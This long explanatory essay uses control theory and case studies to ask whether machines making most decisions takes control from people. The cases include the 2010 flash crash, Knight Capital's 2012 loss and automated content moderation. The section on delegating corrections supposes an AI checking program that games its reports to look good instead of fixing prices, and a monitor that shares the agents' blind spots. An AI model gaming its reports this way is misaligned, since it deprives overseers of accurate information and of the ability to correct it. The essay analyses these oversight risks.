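Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, and each would pay $30 a year to be sure of a train when it snows. The train is worth $300,000 a year to them and costs $200,000 to run. But each resident takes it only once a year, for $10, and drives the rest of the time. Fares bring in only $100,000, so the train closes. If the town had voted for a tax of $20 each to keep it, every resident would have been $10 better off.

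This happens when each choice has a small effect on something people share and the person choosing bears little of that effect. Someone who drives on a sunny day instead of taking the train saves some trouble, but the lost fare brings the railway slightly closer to closing for everyone. The result is worst when it is hard to reverse, as when the railway company sells the land. When people bear the consequences of their own choices, small decisions usually add up well. For example, if people buy more pears than plums, the shop stocks more pears.

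Kahn's reply shows that decisions that each carry little weight can together settle something important. But it gives little support to the idea that whoever makes most of those decisions is in control. Suppose every resident hands their travel bookings to an AI assistant, which books a car in good weather and the train in snow, just as the residents did. The machines' share of travel decisions goes from 0 to 100%, and the railway still closes. The residents weren't in control, because they wanted to keep the railway and lost it. The assistants weren't either, because none of them had any aim for the railway.

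Many small decisions can therefore take an outcome out of people's control without putting machines in control of it, as in the example of the random number generator wired to the boiler. AI systems could plausibly make such losses more common. An assistant that always looks for the cheapest trip won't take the train out of habit or loyalty, as some residents did. If all the assistants are copies of one model, they may also switch to a new bus service in the same week, before anyone notices that the railway is in trouble.

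Kahn's remedy was to put the large decision to people directly. According to the website Living Economics, markets offer consumers small decisions, and only a government can offer voters the large one, though special interests or a lack of foresight often keep it from doing so. AI assistants could make it easier to ask, for instance by collecting 10,000 residents' answers in an afternoon. Someone would still have to notice that the railway was at risk and ask the question while it could still be saved.

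## How much information a controller needs

According to the bandwidth and speed versions of the argument from throughput, people will give machines too little information or give it too late. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines and processes on target, has exact results on both problems. In these results, how much information a controller needs, and how soon, depends on how fast errors grow when nobody corrects them, not on how many actions the machine takes.

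### Bits that make a difference

A child in the back seat of a car can turn a toy steering wheel for an hour without affecting the route. Her hands produce plenty of information, but none of it reaches the road. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that counts only the information that gets through. An agent's *empowerment* is the largest amount of information its actions could pass to its own later observations:

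empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is what the agent observes afterwards. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits that *S* reveals about *A*, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Empowerment is zero if the actions change nothing the agent can observe. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, empowerment is log₂ *N* bits if the agent can bring about any of *N* distinguishable states at will. A lift passenger who can reach any of eight floors has 3 bits of empowerment. Pressing the fifth-floor button twenty times adds nothing, because actions with the same effect count as one.

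The child can see her toy wheel turn, so her empowerment over everything she sees is above zero. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) deals with this by adding a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent wants to control. If the sensor registers only where the car goes, her empowerment is zero. A program that fills a disk nobody reads also has zero empowerment if the sensor registers only what happens outside the disk.

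Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. The measure also ignores goals, so it can't show whether people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig's *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) proves how empowerment is related to achieving goals. If a passenger reliably reaches whichever of eight equally likely floors she wants, the lift's movements reveal 3 bits about her goal. Those bits can reach the lift only through her actions, so her empowerment must be at least 3 bits.

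Control requires bits that make a difference, but having them isn't enough. Suppose a lift has a million settings for the colour of its lights but stops at only one floor. Its passengers have about 20 bits of empowerment but can't reach any other floor. If an electrician instead wires every button to the wrong floor, anyone who knows the wiring can work out from the lift's movements where each passenger wanted to go, but passengers can't get there until they learn the wiring too. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, measures of empowerment and goal attainment were correlated, but they ranked the same situation best only about half the time.

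### Matching responses to disturbances

How many of these bits a controller needs depends on what it has to counter. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied this question in the 1950s. Requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues list among their requirements for control, comes from his answer.

Suppose a ferry pilot is aiming for one berth on the far bank. The current carries the ferry up to three berths downstream, and he can steer back by up to two.

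| Current carries the ferry | Steer straight | Steer back 1 berth | Steer back 2 berths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | On target | 1 too far upstream | 2 too far upstream |
| 1 berth | 1 too far downstream | On target | 1 too far upstream |
| 2 berths | 2 too far downstream | 1 too far downstream | On target |
| 3 berths | 3 too far downstream | 2 too far downstream | 1 too far downstream |

A pilot who knows the current can hit the target unless it carries him three berths, when the best he can do is land one berth away. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) illustrates requisite variety with the same shortfall of three responses to four disturbances. The rule, which *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) takes from Ashby, is

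number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose a pilot has three possible responses to four possible disturbances, and each response leads to a different berth under each disturbance. The pilot can't always land at the same berth, because four divided by three is more than one. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* quotes Ashby's conclusion that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety".

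When some disturbances are more likely than others, entropy takes the place of the counts:

*H*(outcome) ≥ *H*(disturbance) − *H*(response)

If the four currents are equally likely, the disturbance has an entropy of 2 bits. The best pilot steers back two berths half the time, one berth a quarter of the time and not at all the other quarter, so his response has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The remaining uncertainty about where he lands must therefore be at least 0.5 bits, and is actually 0.81 bits.

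This formula assumes that the disturbance alone determines the response. If the pilot acts partly at random, the right-hand side gains a term, as *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) shows:

*H*(outcome) ≥ *H*(disturbance) − *H*(response) + *H*(response | disturbance)

The new term is the part of the response that does not depend on the disturbance. A pilot who chooses among his three options by rolling a die has a response entropy of 1.58 bits, more than the best pilot's, but all of it is random, so the last two terms cancel. His landings have an entropy of about 2.5 bits, compared with 2 bits if he had never touched the wheel. More output from a controller helps only if it depends on the disturbance.

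The law also assumes that no single response gives the same result for two different disturbances. That holds in the table, where no column contains the same entry twice, but often fails elsewhere. A chain ferry, which pulls itself along a chain fixed to both banks, reaches the right berth in any current without anyone making a decision. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) makes the related criticism that Ashby's examples need a separate reaction to each disturbance, whereas one large response can sometimes meet a large change without detailed information about its parts. For example, a harbour master who closes the port before a storm doesn't have to respond to each wave.

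The variety a controller needs depends on how many different responses a machine's decisions call for, not on how many decisions the machine makes. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) describes a robot that handles four types of screw. To handle two more types, it needs enough variety for six situations. By the same reasoning, a million more screws of the original types would multiply its throughput without requiring any new response. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) observes that what Ashby's law requires depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, so anyone who applies the law to AI has to justify the count.

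### What a controller gains by looking

The chain ferry removes uncertainty without anyone measuring the current. Engineers call this *open-loop* control, and control that responds to observations *closed-loop*. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much difference the observations can make. If Δ*H* is the amount by which control reduces the entropy of a system, then

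Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*)

where *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information the controller has about the state of the system. Each bit of information can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the controller could have removed without looking.

Their simplest example works like a coin under a cup. The controller may turn the coin over or leave it alone, and heads and tails are equally likely. Without looking, it can't reduce the uncertainty, because turning over an unknown coin leaves an unknown coin. If it looks, it gains 1 bit and can make sure the coin shows heads. If poor light makes it misread the coin one time in ten, it gains only about 0.53 bits. The coin then ends up heads 90% of the time, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain however fast the controller moves the coin.

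The open-loop term matters for delegation because it covers whatever a principal can rule out in advance. If a company lets a coding agent read its customer database but not change it, nobody has to check whether the agent deletes records. The company has removed that uncertainty with one decision, however many commands the agent runs.

A system can be predictable without being under control. A coin that always lands tails is perfectly predictable, but it is no use to someone who wants heads. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

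Their bound applies to a single control action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes. When a controller measures and acts repeatedly, only new information reduces the uncertainty further. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that correlated measurements can achieve no more than the same number of independent ones, and may achieve less. For example, a manager whose second report copies the first has twice as much to read but learns nothing more about the company.

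### The data-rate theorem

Most systems keep changing between one observation and the next. A broom balanced on a fingertip leans further the longer nobody corrects it. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues ask how many bits per unit of time a controller must receive to stabilise such a system. The *data-rate theorem* gives an exact answer for linear systems, in which doubling an initial error doubles the later error. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter.

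Any error in a linear system is a combination of *modes*, each of which grows or shrinks by its own factor λ per step. To keep the errors from growing without limit, the controller must receive more than

Σ log₂|λ| bits per step

where the sum includes only the unstable modes, whose errors grow. The table gives the requirement for a system with one mode.

| An uncorrected error | Factor per step | Bits per step needed |
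|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.5 | 0 |
| Grows by 10% | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Doubles | 2 | 1 |
| Grows tenfold | 10 | 3.3 |

Suppose a controller knows only that a broom's tip is within a range of 8 centimetres. If errors double each step, that range grows to 16 centimetres one step later. One bit, indicating whether the tip is in the left or right half, brings it back to 8. So one bit per step exactly offsets the doubling. But draughts keep adding new errors, so in practice the controller needs slightly more than one bit per step.

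A stable system, such as a marble in a bowl, needs no bits at all. A marble that someone nudges a thousand times a second will still roll back towards the middle each time. In the same way, a machine may take any number of actions without its principal having to send a single correction, provided its errors die out by themselves. It may then have an enormous throughput ratio and need no bandwidth. (A principal who wants to change the goal still has to send the new one.)

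*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the smallest number of different messages that is enough if the controller receives exactly one per step. If errors grow by a factor of λ each step, that number is λ rounded down to a whole number, plus one. The controller needs two possible messages, such as "left" and "right", when λ is below 2, and three when λ is exactly 2.

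The controller in their scheme normally treats the error as within known limits and uses each bit to find its direction. Occasionally it uses a bit to check whether the error is still within those limits. If an unusually strong gust has pushed the broom outside them, the controller stops correcting and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the broom again. A one-bit controller can therefore recover from large shocks, as long as they are rare enough.

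The theorem guarantees only that errors stay finite, and they can still be large. Suppose each draught moves the broom by at most 1 centimetre and the controller gets one bit per step. The best it can guarantee is an error of no more than

1 / (1 − λ/2) centimetres

That is 4 centimetres if errors grow by 50% each step, 20 if they grow by 90%, and 200 if they grow by 99%. A controller with barely enough information can therefore perform almost as badly as one with too little.

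Extra bits reduce the error a lot at first, then hardly at all. Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, give a formula for the smallest error a controller can guarantee not to exceed at a given bit rate. If the broom's errors double each step, that error is 2 centimetres at two bits per step and 1.03 centimetres at six. No bit rate gets it below 1 centimetre, because a draught can always move the broom after the latest measurement.

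Musk's brain implant would make sense as a remedy only if there were an absolute threshold of this kind. A faster link would greatly help someone just short of the required rate but would hardly help someone already well above it.

### A thousand agents and one person

Suppose the owner of a thousand shops has an AI agent set the prices in each one. An agent that sets its price slightly too high misreads the results and raises it further, so the gap between its price and the one the owner wants doubles every minute. If the agents drift independently, there are a thousand unstable modes, each needing one bit of information a minute. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* describes each such mode as requiring its own reliable stream of messages.

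A thousand bits a minute is about 17 bits a second, more than the 10 a fast typist produces. The owner could keep at most 600 agents on target, and would have to give each correction in the most compact form possible. So the bandwidth version of the argument is correct in this case. But the shortfall would be the same whether each agent changed its price once or a million times a minute, as long as the errors doubled at the same rate. In this example, the required rate in bits is the number of separately drifting agents divided by the doubling time.

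| Agents | How their errors grow | Bits per second needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Separately, doubling every minute | 17 |
| 1,000 | Separately, doubling every hour | 0.28 |
| 1 million | Separately, doubling every day | 12 |
| 10 | Separately, doubling every second | 10 |
| 1,000 | As one shared error, doubling every minute | 0.017 |

The last row describes agents that all drift together, for instance because they take their prices from the same list and that list contains an error. The owner then needs to send only about one bit a minute.

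Copies of one AI model don't belong in that row just because they make similar errors. If all the agents tend to overprice at the same time, and the differences between their prices also double every minute, the owner has to correct those differences too and again needs a thousand bits a minute. One bit is enough only if the differences shrink or never arise. Agents that keep separate memories may start out alike and still end up needing separate corrections.

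Even in the first row, two people could supply the bits that one person can't. Humanity has far more capacity than any single principal, although people would have to agree on the right prices and divide the shops between them. The owner can also stop all the agents with a single command, which takes very few bits. The owner needs the full bandwidth only to keep the agents running and on target, so an owner who lacks it may still be able to shut them down, but would lose the agents' work.

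All these figures are lower bounds for idealised systems. They assume that the owner knows how errors grow, that the corrections arrive intact and that the agents carry them out exactly. Real corrections will usually take more bits. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) also shows that the controller's information has to be about the unstable part of the system. Readings from shops whose prices are steady don't count towards the thousand bits.

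Mistakes in the messages raise the requirement further. If an agent receives a correction incorrectly, the resulting error keeps growing until another message corrects it. The chance that a mistake is still uncorrected must therefore fall quickly over time, which is the main idea of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. A channel that carries plenty of bits on average may still be too unreliable.

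AI agents aren't linear systems, so the formula for linear systems doesn't give the amount of information needed to control them. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that a similar growth rate for a nonlinear system is not necessarily the threshold for controlling it, and that a system can stay predictable while following the wrong path after a fault. An agent that kept charging the same wrong price would need no bits for stability, but its owner would still have to notice the mistake and send the right price.

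### When the correction comes too late

Bandwidth is no help to a controller whose corrections arrive too late. If an error grows at a continuous rate *r*, then during a delay τ it multiplies by

*e*^(*r*τ)

For an error that doubles every minute, *r* is about 0.69 per minute. The error grows by a factor of 1,024 during a ten-minute delay and by a factor of about a million during a twenty-minute delay. With the longer delay, an overcharge of 1 cent would grow to more than $10,000 before the owner's first correction took effect, however much information that correction contained.

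In the idealised theory, a fixed delay makes the remaining errors larger but doesn't make them infinite. The trouble is that real systems have limits. The shop's customers leave, or the broom hits the floor. If the harm becomes permanent once the error reaches a certain size, the time available is

τ = doubling time × log₂(size at which harm is permanent / size at which someone notices)

Suppose the owner notices an overcharge when it reaches 1% and loses her customers for good at 64%. If the overcharge doubles every minute, she has six minutes to decide what to do and get the agent to do it. A monitor twice as sensitive would alert her at 0.5% and give her only one more minute. Slowing the drift so that errors took two minutes to double would give her six more. Because the time gained grows only logarithmically with the monitor's sensitivity, slowing the growth of errors is often a better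 use of effort.

The philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg discusses such delays in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). He uses the term "cybernetic feedback shift" for the abrupt change in a system's behaviour when its controller becomes fast enough to keep up with it. The change also happens in reverse. He writes that a controller that falls behind can make a system "suddenly become worse than useless".

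His example is steering a boat. Suppose a boat is 1 degree off course and would stay exactly 1 degree off if nobody steered. The helmsman sees its heading two seconds late, and every second he turns it back by the whole error he sees. From the moment it went off course, the boat's error in degrees runs

1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4

and the swings keep getting wider. He keeps correcting errors that he has already corrected. If he turned back by only a third of what he saw, the swings would die out. So a slow controller can sometimes stay in charge by doing less, but only if the boat's errors don't grow much in the meantime.

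Chin and colleagues count too little reaction time as a kind of insufficient variety, but separating the two is useful because they have different remedies. Someone with too few responses needs more options or more helpers. More options don't help someone who learns of a problem too late, and more helpers may add to the delay if they have to confer first.

A situation can also be too fast for people even when machines make hardly any decisions. Sandberg points out that a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough time for the two governments to talk, but only about 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. One accidental launch would barely change the number of decisions made in the world, but the people responding might have no time to think.

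### The argument from speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* applies the speed version of the argument to civilisation as a whole. AI may cause very rapid change, but people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so their involvement could become negligible. The piece concludes that the future is likely to be bad for people if they aren't continually involved in choosing it.

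The theory of delay supports the middle step of this argument. However intelligent a controller is, it can't contain a growing error that doubles many times before it responds. But the time people have depends on how fast errors grow in the world, which may be much slower than the machine computes. Sandberg notes that large physical things respond sluggishly to fast controllers. An agent may calculate a million prices a second, but customers take longer to react to them, and a shop takes longer still to go bankrupt. A computer's clock speed therefore isn't enough to show that people have too little time.

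Speed can also mean different things. AI Impacts distinguishes AI systems that act faster than the people they replace from faster development of AI, faster invention of other technologies such as weapons, and faster changes in society. For the last three, the relevant delay may be the time a parliament takes to pass a law. If the number of new weapons in use doubles every six months and a law takes two years to pass, there will be 16 times as many by the time the law takes effect. The law would come too late even if every owner had full control of their weapons.

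The argument is weaker where it assumes that people must be continually involved. People can stay away from a system for a long time without harm if it corrects its own errors, but their absence is dangerous if errors grow. The argument from speed doesn't settle which of these systems a future full of fast AI would more closely resemble. AI Impacts itself lists the objection that intentional steering may not play a large role in whether civilisations survive.

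Another of its counterarguments is that AI will also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. Sandberg argues more generally that nothing changes if a controller and the thing it controls both become ten times faster. But people don't speed up, so they benefit from this only if the faster controller is a machine. The owner of the thousand shops can keep up with her pricing agents only by letting another machine correct them.

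### Handing correction to other machines

People already delegate corrections that have to come faster than they can react. Within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, a car's airbag control unit determines whether to fire the airbag, and in Japan, earthquake detectors stop trains before the shock wave reaches them. Sandberg describes an older version with human delegates. If a province can rebel and fortify itself before troops arrive from the capital, the empire can survive only by giving local governors the power to respond, but those governors then have troops of their own.

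Ashby's theory also covers delegation. *What is a Systems Approach?* distinguishes the regulator, which counters disturbances, from the part of the system that sets the regulator's goal. The regulator needs enough variety to handle whatever goes wrong, but a person who delegates to it needs only enough to specify the outcome she wants. At 10 bits a second, she can give 36,000 bits of instructions in an hour, enough to pick out one instruction from 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰. That is enough to specify most price lists, provided she knows what she wants.

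Suppose the owner installs a program that compares every price with her list once a second and corrects the agents directly, so their errors have no time to grow. If the program's own error doubles every week, she has to send it only about one bit a week. That is about ten million times less information than she had to send before, although the machines set as many prices as they did and now also correct the agents.

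In exchange, she has to trust that the program is checking the right thing. Sandberg discusses this problem in circuit breakers, which halt trading in a falling market. They stop the events their designers described in advance but may let anything else through, which can create a false sense of security. Similarly, a program that checks prices won't detect that an agent has started promising customers free delivery.

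The checking program also needs to make different errors from the agents. If the owner builds it on the same AI model, both may misread the same line in her list, and the program will confirm the mistake. Its reports then add little to what the agents already told her. A simpler program with different weaknesses might catch more mistakes, even if it is less capable on most tasks.

The list also doesn't guarantee that the program will follow it. Sandberg regards a circuit breaker as a delegate of the regulator that installs it, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that such delegation is doubly hard when the delegate is an AI. A capable checking program might learn to make its reports to her look better instead of improving the prices, like the bank staff who opened fake accounts to meet a target. She would then receive the right number of bits every week but learn nothing from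 them about the shops.

Finally, the owner depends on the program continuing to run. If it stops, the agents' errors start doubling every minute again, and she is as slow as before. If she checked only once a day, the errors could double 1,440 times before she found out. A simple protection is to make each agent freeze its price whenever it hasn't received a signal from the program for ten seconds. The shops would lose some sales during a breakdown, but she would have time to respond.

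## Fields where machines already make most of the decisions

Programs place orders on stock exchanges faster than any person could check them, so exchanges already use safeguards like the shop owner's automatic freeze. Machines also make many or most of the decisions in social media moderation and in the writing of new web articles. If a high throughput ratio took control away from people, people should already have lost control in these fields.

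### The machine share of trading

The machine share of trading depends on the market and on what people count. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) used futures trading records from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. From November 2016 to October 2018, automated systems handled 84.4% of the volume in currency futures, 73.7% in share-index futures and 55.5% in agricultural futures. They handled none of the volume in electricity futures, because traders arranged all of those deals off the electronic platform.

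Algorithms made about 54% of share trades by value on India's National Stock Exchange by the end of February 2025, according to Business Standard (2025), although people had accounted for most of the value until the financial year 2023–24. Mampatta (2026), in *On the way out?*, reports that the proportion of turnover handled by human dealers fell from over 60% to about 25% in eleven years. By June 2026, traders who keep their computers at the exchange to trade faster had accounted for a record 43.4% of share turnover in the financial year so far, according to *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026).

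WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and resell within seconds or less, at just over half of volume in American shares. CMS's *ESMA* (2014) reports that ESMA, the European markets regulator, studied 100 stocks in May 2013 and got 24% or 43%, depending on its method. Coalition Greenwich, a consultancy, finds that investment institutions send nearly 40% of their share orders through algorithms. These figures can all be right, since a high-frequency firm may buy and sell the same share fifty times in a day, while a pension fund may buy it once and keep it for ten years.

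People still set the goals. BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* describes execution algorithms as programs that buy or sell a predefined amount according to the user's instructions. If a pension fund decides to sell a million shares, its program may split the sale into thousands of small orders, but they all carry out that one decision. High-frequency trading programs choose what to trade with much less guidance, though their owners choose the strategy and limits.

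Machines and people also tend to decide different things. Haynes and Roberts found that in many products, automated traders closed their positions within a day, often within a minute, while manual traders held theirs for much longer. Machines can therefore make most of the trades without making most of the decisions about who owns what at the end of the week.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and securities. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

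Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had handled an earlier sale of similar size by combining manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

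High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them. When other buyers held back, these traders passed the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. Nearly all of this trading cancelled out, but it still did harm because it raised the volume. The fund's program was set to sell a share of total volume, using volume as a sign that the market could take more, so it sold faster.

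At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the exchange's software pauses a contract when a chain of automatic orders would move its price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause, traders can submit, change and cancel orders, but no trade goes through. The exchange then reopens the market with an auction, as it does each morning.

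Pauses had a very different effect on individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms feared that their data were wrong, and others that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number withdrew altogether, and some that went back to manual trading could follow only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few firms still trading, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Firms had posted these placeholder prices only because they had to quote something.

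The exchange's pause stopped everyone from trading at once, which gave buyers time to gather before trading resumed. When a firm paused on its own, it withdrew its buy orders while others kept selling. Each firm controlled its own risk this way, but together their pauses made the market worse.

People repaired part of the damage that evening, when the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. An investor who had sold at 50% below that level got nothing back. Firms told investigators that they had been less willing to buy because they were unsure which trades would stand, so the power to cancel trades had helped to drive buyers away.

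Researchers still dispute how much high-frequency traders were to blame for the 2010 flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' buying and selling followed prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. High-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a fund's sale of 75,000. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. Nanex, a market data company, rejected the official account of how the fund's program carried out the sale.

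### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million after one technician made a mistake.

Knight used a program to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to market. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether the function still worked.

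On 1 August, a signal now used for the new code switched on the old function on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 e-mails that named the old function. Nobody acted on the e-mails, because Knight hadn't designed such messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

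The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

Engineers then tried to fix the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to use the old function too. More staff or a higher-bandwidth link to the machine would not have helped, because the engineers had misunderstood the fault. Disconnecting the program would have helped, but Knight had no written guidance on when to do that.

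To prevent this kind of accident, the SEC had required brokers since 2011 to have controls that block orders above preset limits. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate saying that it had "processes" to comply. The SEC issued its order against Knight 14 months after the loss. By then Knight had combined with another trading firm.

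### Halts and price limits

Some price moves end before anyone could respond to them. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They found 18,520 cases, about 14 per trading day, in which a price ticked at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They cited evidence that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that she is in trouble. Moves shorter than roughly that followed a different statistical pattern, which Johnson and colleagues attributed to machines trading mainly with other machines.

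No person could have stopped those moves in time. Anyone whose automatic order sold at the bottom lost money, but most investors never noticed the moves and markets kept working, so people can be too slow to stop an event without losing control of the market. The cause may also be more ordinary than a new machine ecology. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed many such crashes on a type of order, allowed by American market rules, that trades on one exchange without a check for better prices elsewhere.

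After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges began pausing trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five, according to MarketWatch. From 2013, they replaced these pauses with price bands, which block trades outside a range around the recent average price. People take months to agree on such rules, but computers then apply them in a fraction of a second because the rules don't depend on why the price is moving.

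The evidence on how well trading halts work is mixed. Prices began to recover immediately after the CME's five-second pause, but the selling might have run out without it. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, and a working group of exchanges and firms later judged that the halts had worked as intended.

On 24 August 2015, by contrast, the price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, which traders couldn't value while some of the shares weren't trading. China had a worse experience in January 2016, when its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5% and a close for the day after a fall of 7%. Falling prices triggered both twice in the rule's first four days, probably because investors who expected the market to close hurried to sell while they still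 could. The regulator then suspended the rule. Individual investors did most of the trading in China, so machine speed was not the main problem.

Halts act after prices have begun to move, so regulators also want controls that stop a bad order before it reaches the market, the kind that Knight lacked. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) drops a 2015 proposal to require such controls at trading firms, their brokers and exchanges. The agency adopted more general principles for exchanges instead. In Europe, Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes guidance on the controls that firms should have. The briefing, which ESMA calls nonbinding, includes a section on the use of AI in trading. India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) says it has firms register their trading algorithms.

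### Content moderation

Social media companies use programs called classifiers to identify posts that break a rule. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest platforms to give users a reason for removing or restricting a post, and to send a copy of that reason to the public DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, counted about 353 million moderation decisions that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the EU database in its first 100 days. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, examined 156 million decisions from the first two months and found that platforms had detected and decided most cases by automated means. These shares depend on the accuracy of the platforms' own reports. X, formerly Twitter, reported that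 it used no automation, and Trujillo and colleagues found more inconsistencies in its entries than in those of any other platform.

The number of decisions also depends on company policy and on how companies report their decisions. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. This gap is unlikely to reflect an equally large difference in how users behaved or in how much power the companies' classifiers held. A company that closes a spammer's account could report one decision for the account, or one for the account and a thousand more for its posts.

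Users can appeal, and the DSA forbids platforms to settle these appeals by automated means alone. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024 and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them. The share of all removals that were wrong may differ from 30%, because people appeal more often when they think they have a case and the figure excludes mistakes that users never contested. Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body, though its rulings don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025 these bodies handled only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found against the platform in 52% of those they closed.

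The counterfactual test helps show who controls the outcome. A classifier determines whether a photograph stays up, but it has no preference either way. If the company changes its rules, staff retrain the classifier or adjust the score at which it removes posts, and the outcome changes. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop using automated systems to look for less serious violations and would act on those mostly when users reported them. It later said that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half.

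European and national laws determine which content is illegal, but platforms make most removals under their own terms of service. For those removals, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly affects the procedure. If a platform deletes a woman's holiday photographs, for example, the DSA can get her an explanation and a review, but it doesn't require the platform to share her view of what is decent. She has the least control of anyone involved, and she would have had little more if an employee had deleted the photographs by hand.

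In 2020 YouTube came close to running an experiment on the share of decisions made by machines. When the pandemic sent its reviewers home, it let software remove more videos without a person looking at them first. It removed 11.4 million videos in three months, about twice as many as in the previous three. It also restored about half of the videos whose owners appealed, up from about a quarter. The higher machine share brought more mistakes, which YouTube had expected because it preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Later that year it gave more of the work back to people. Its managers remained in charge of the policy throughout, but thousands of people who made videos lost control over whether anyone could see them.

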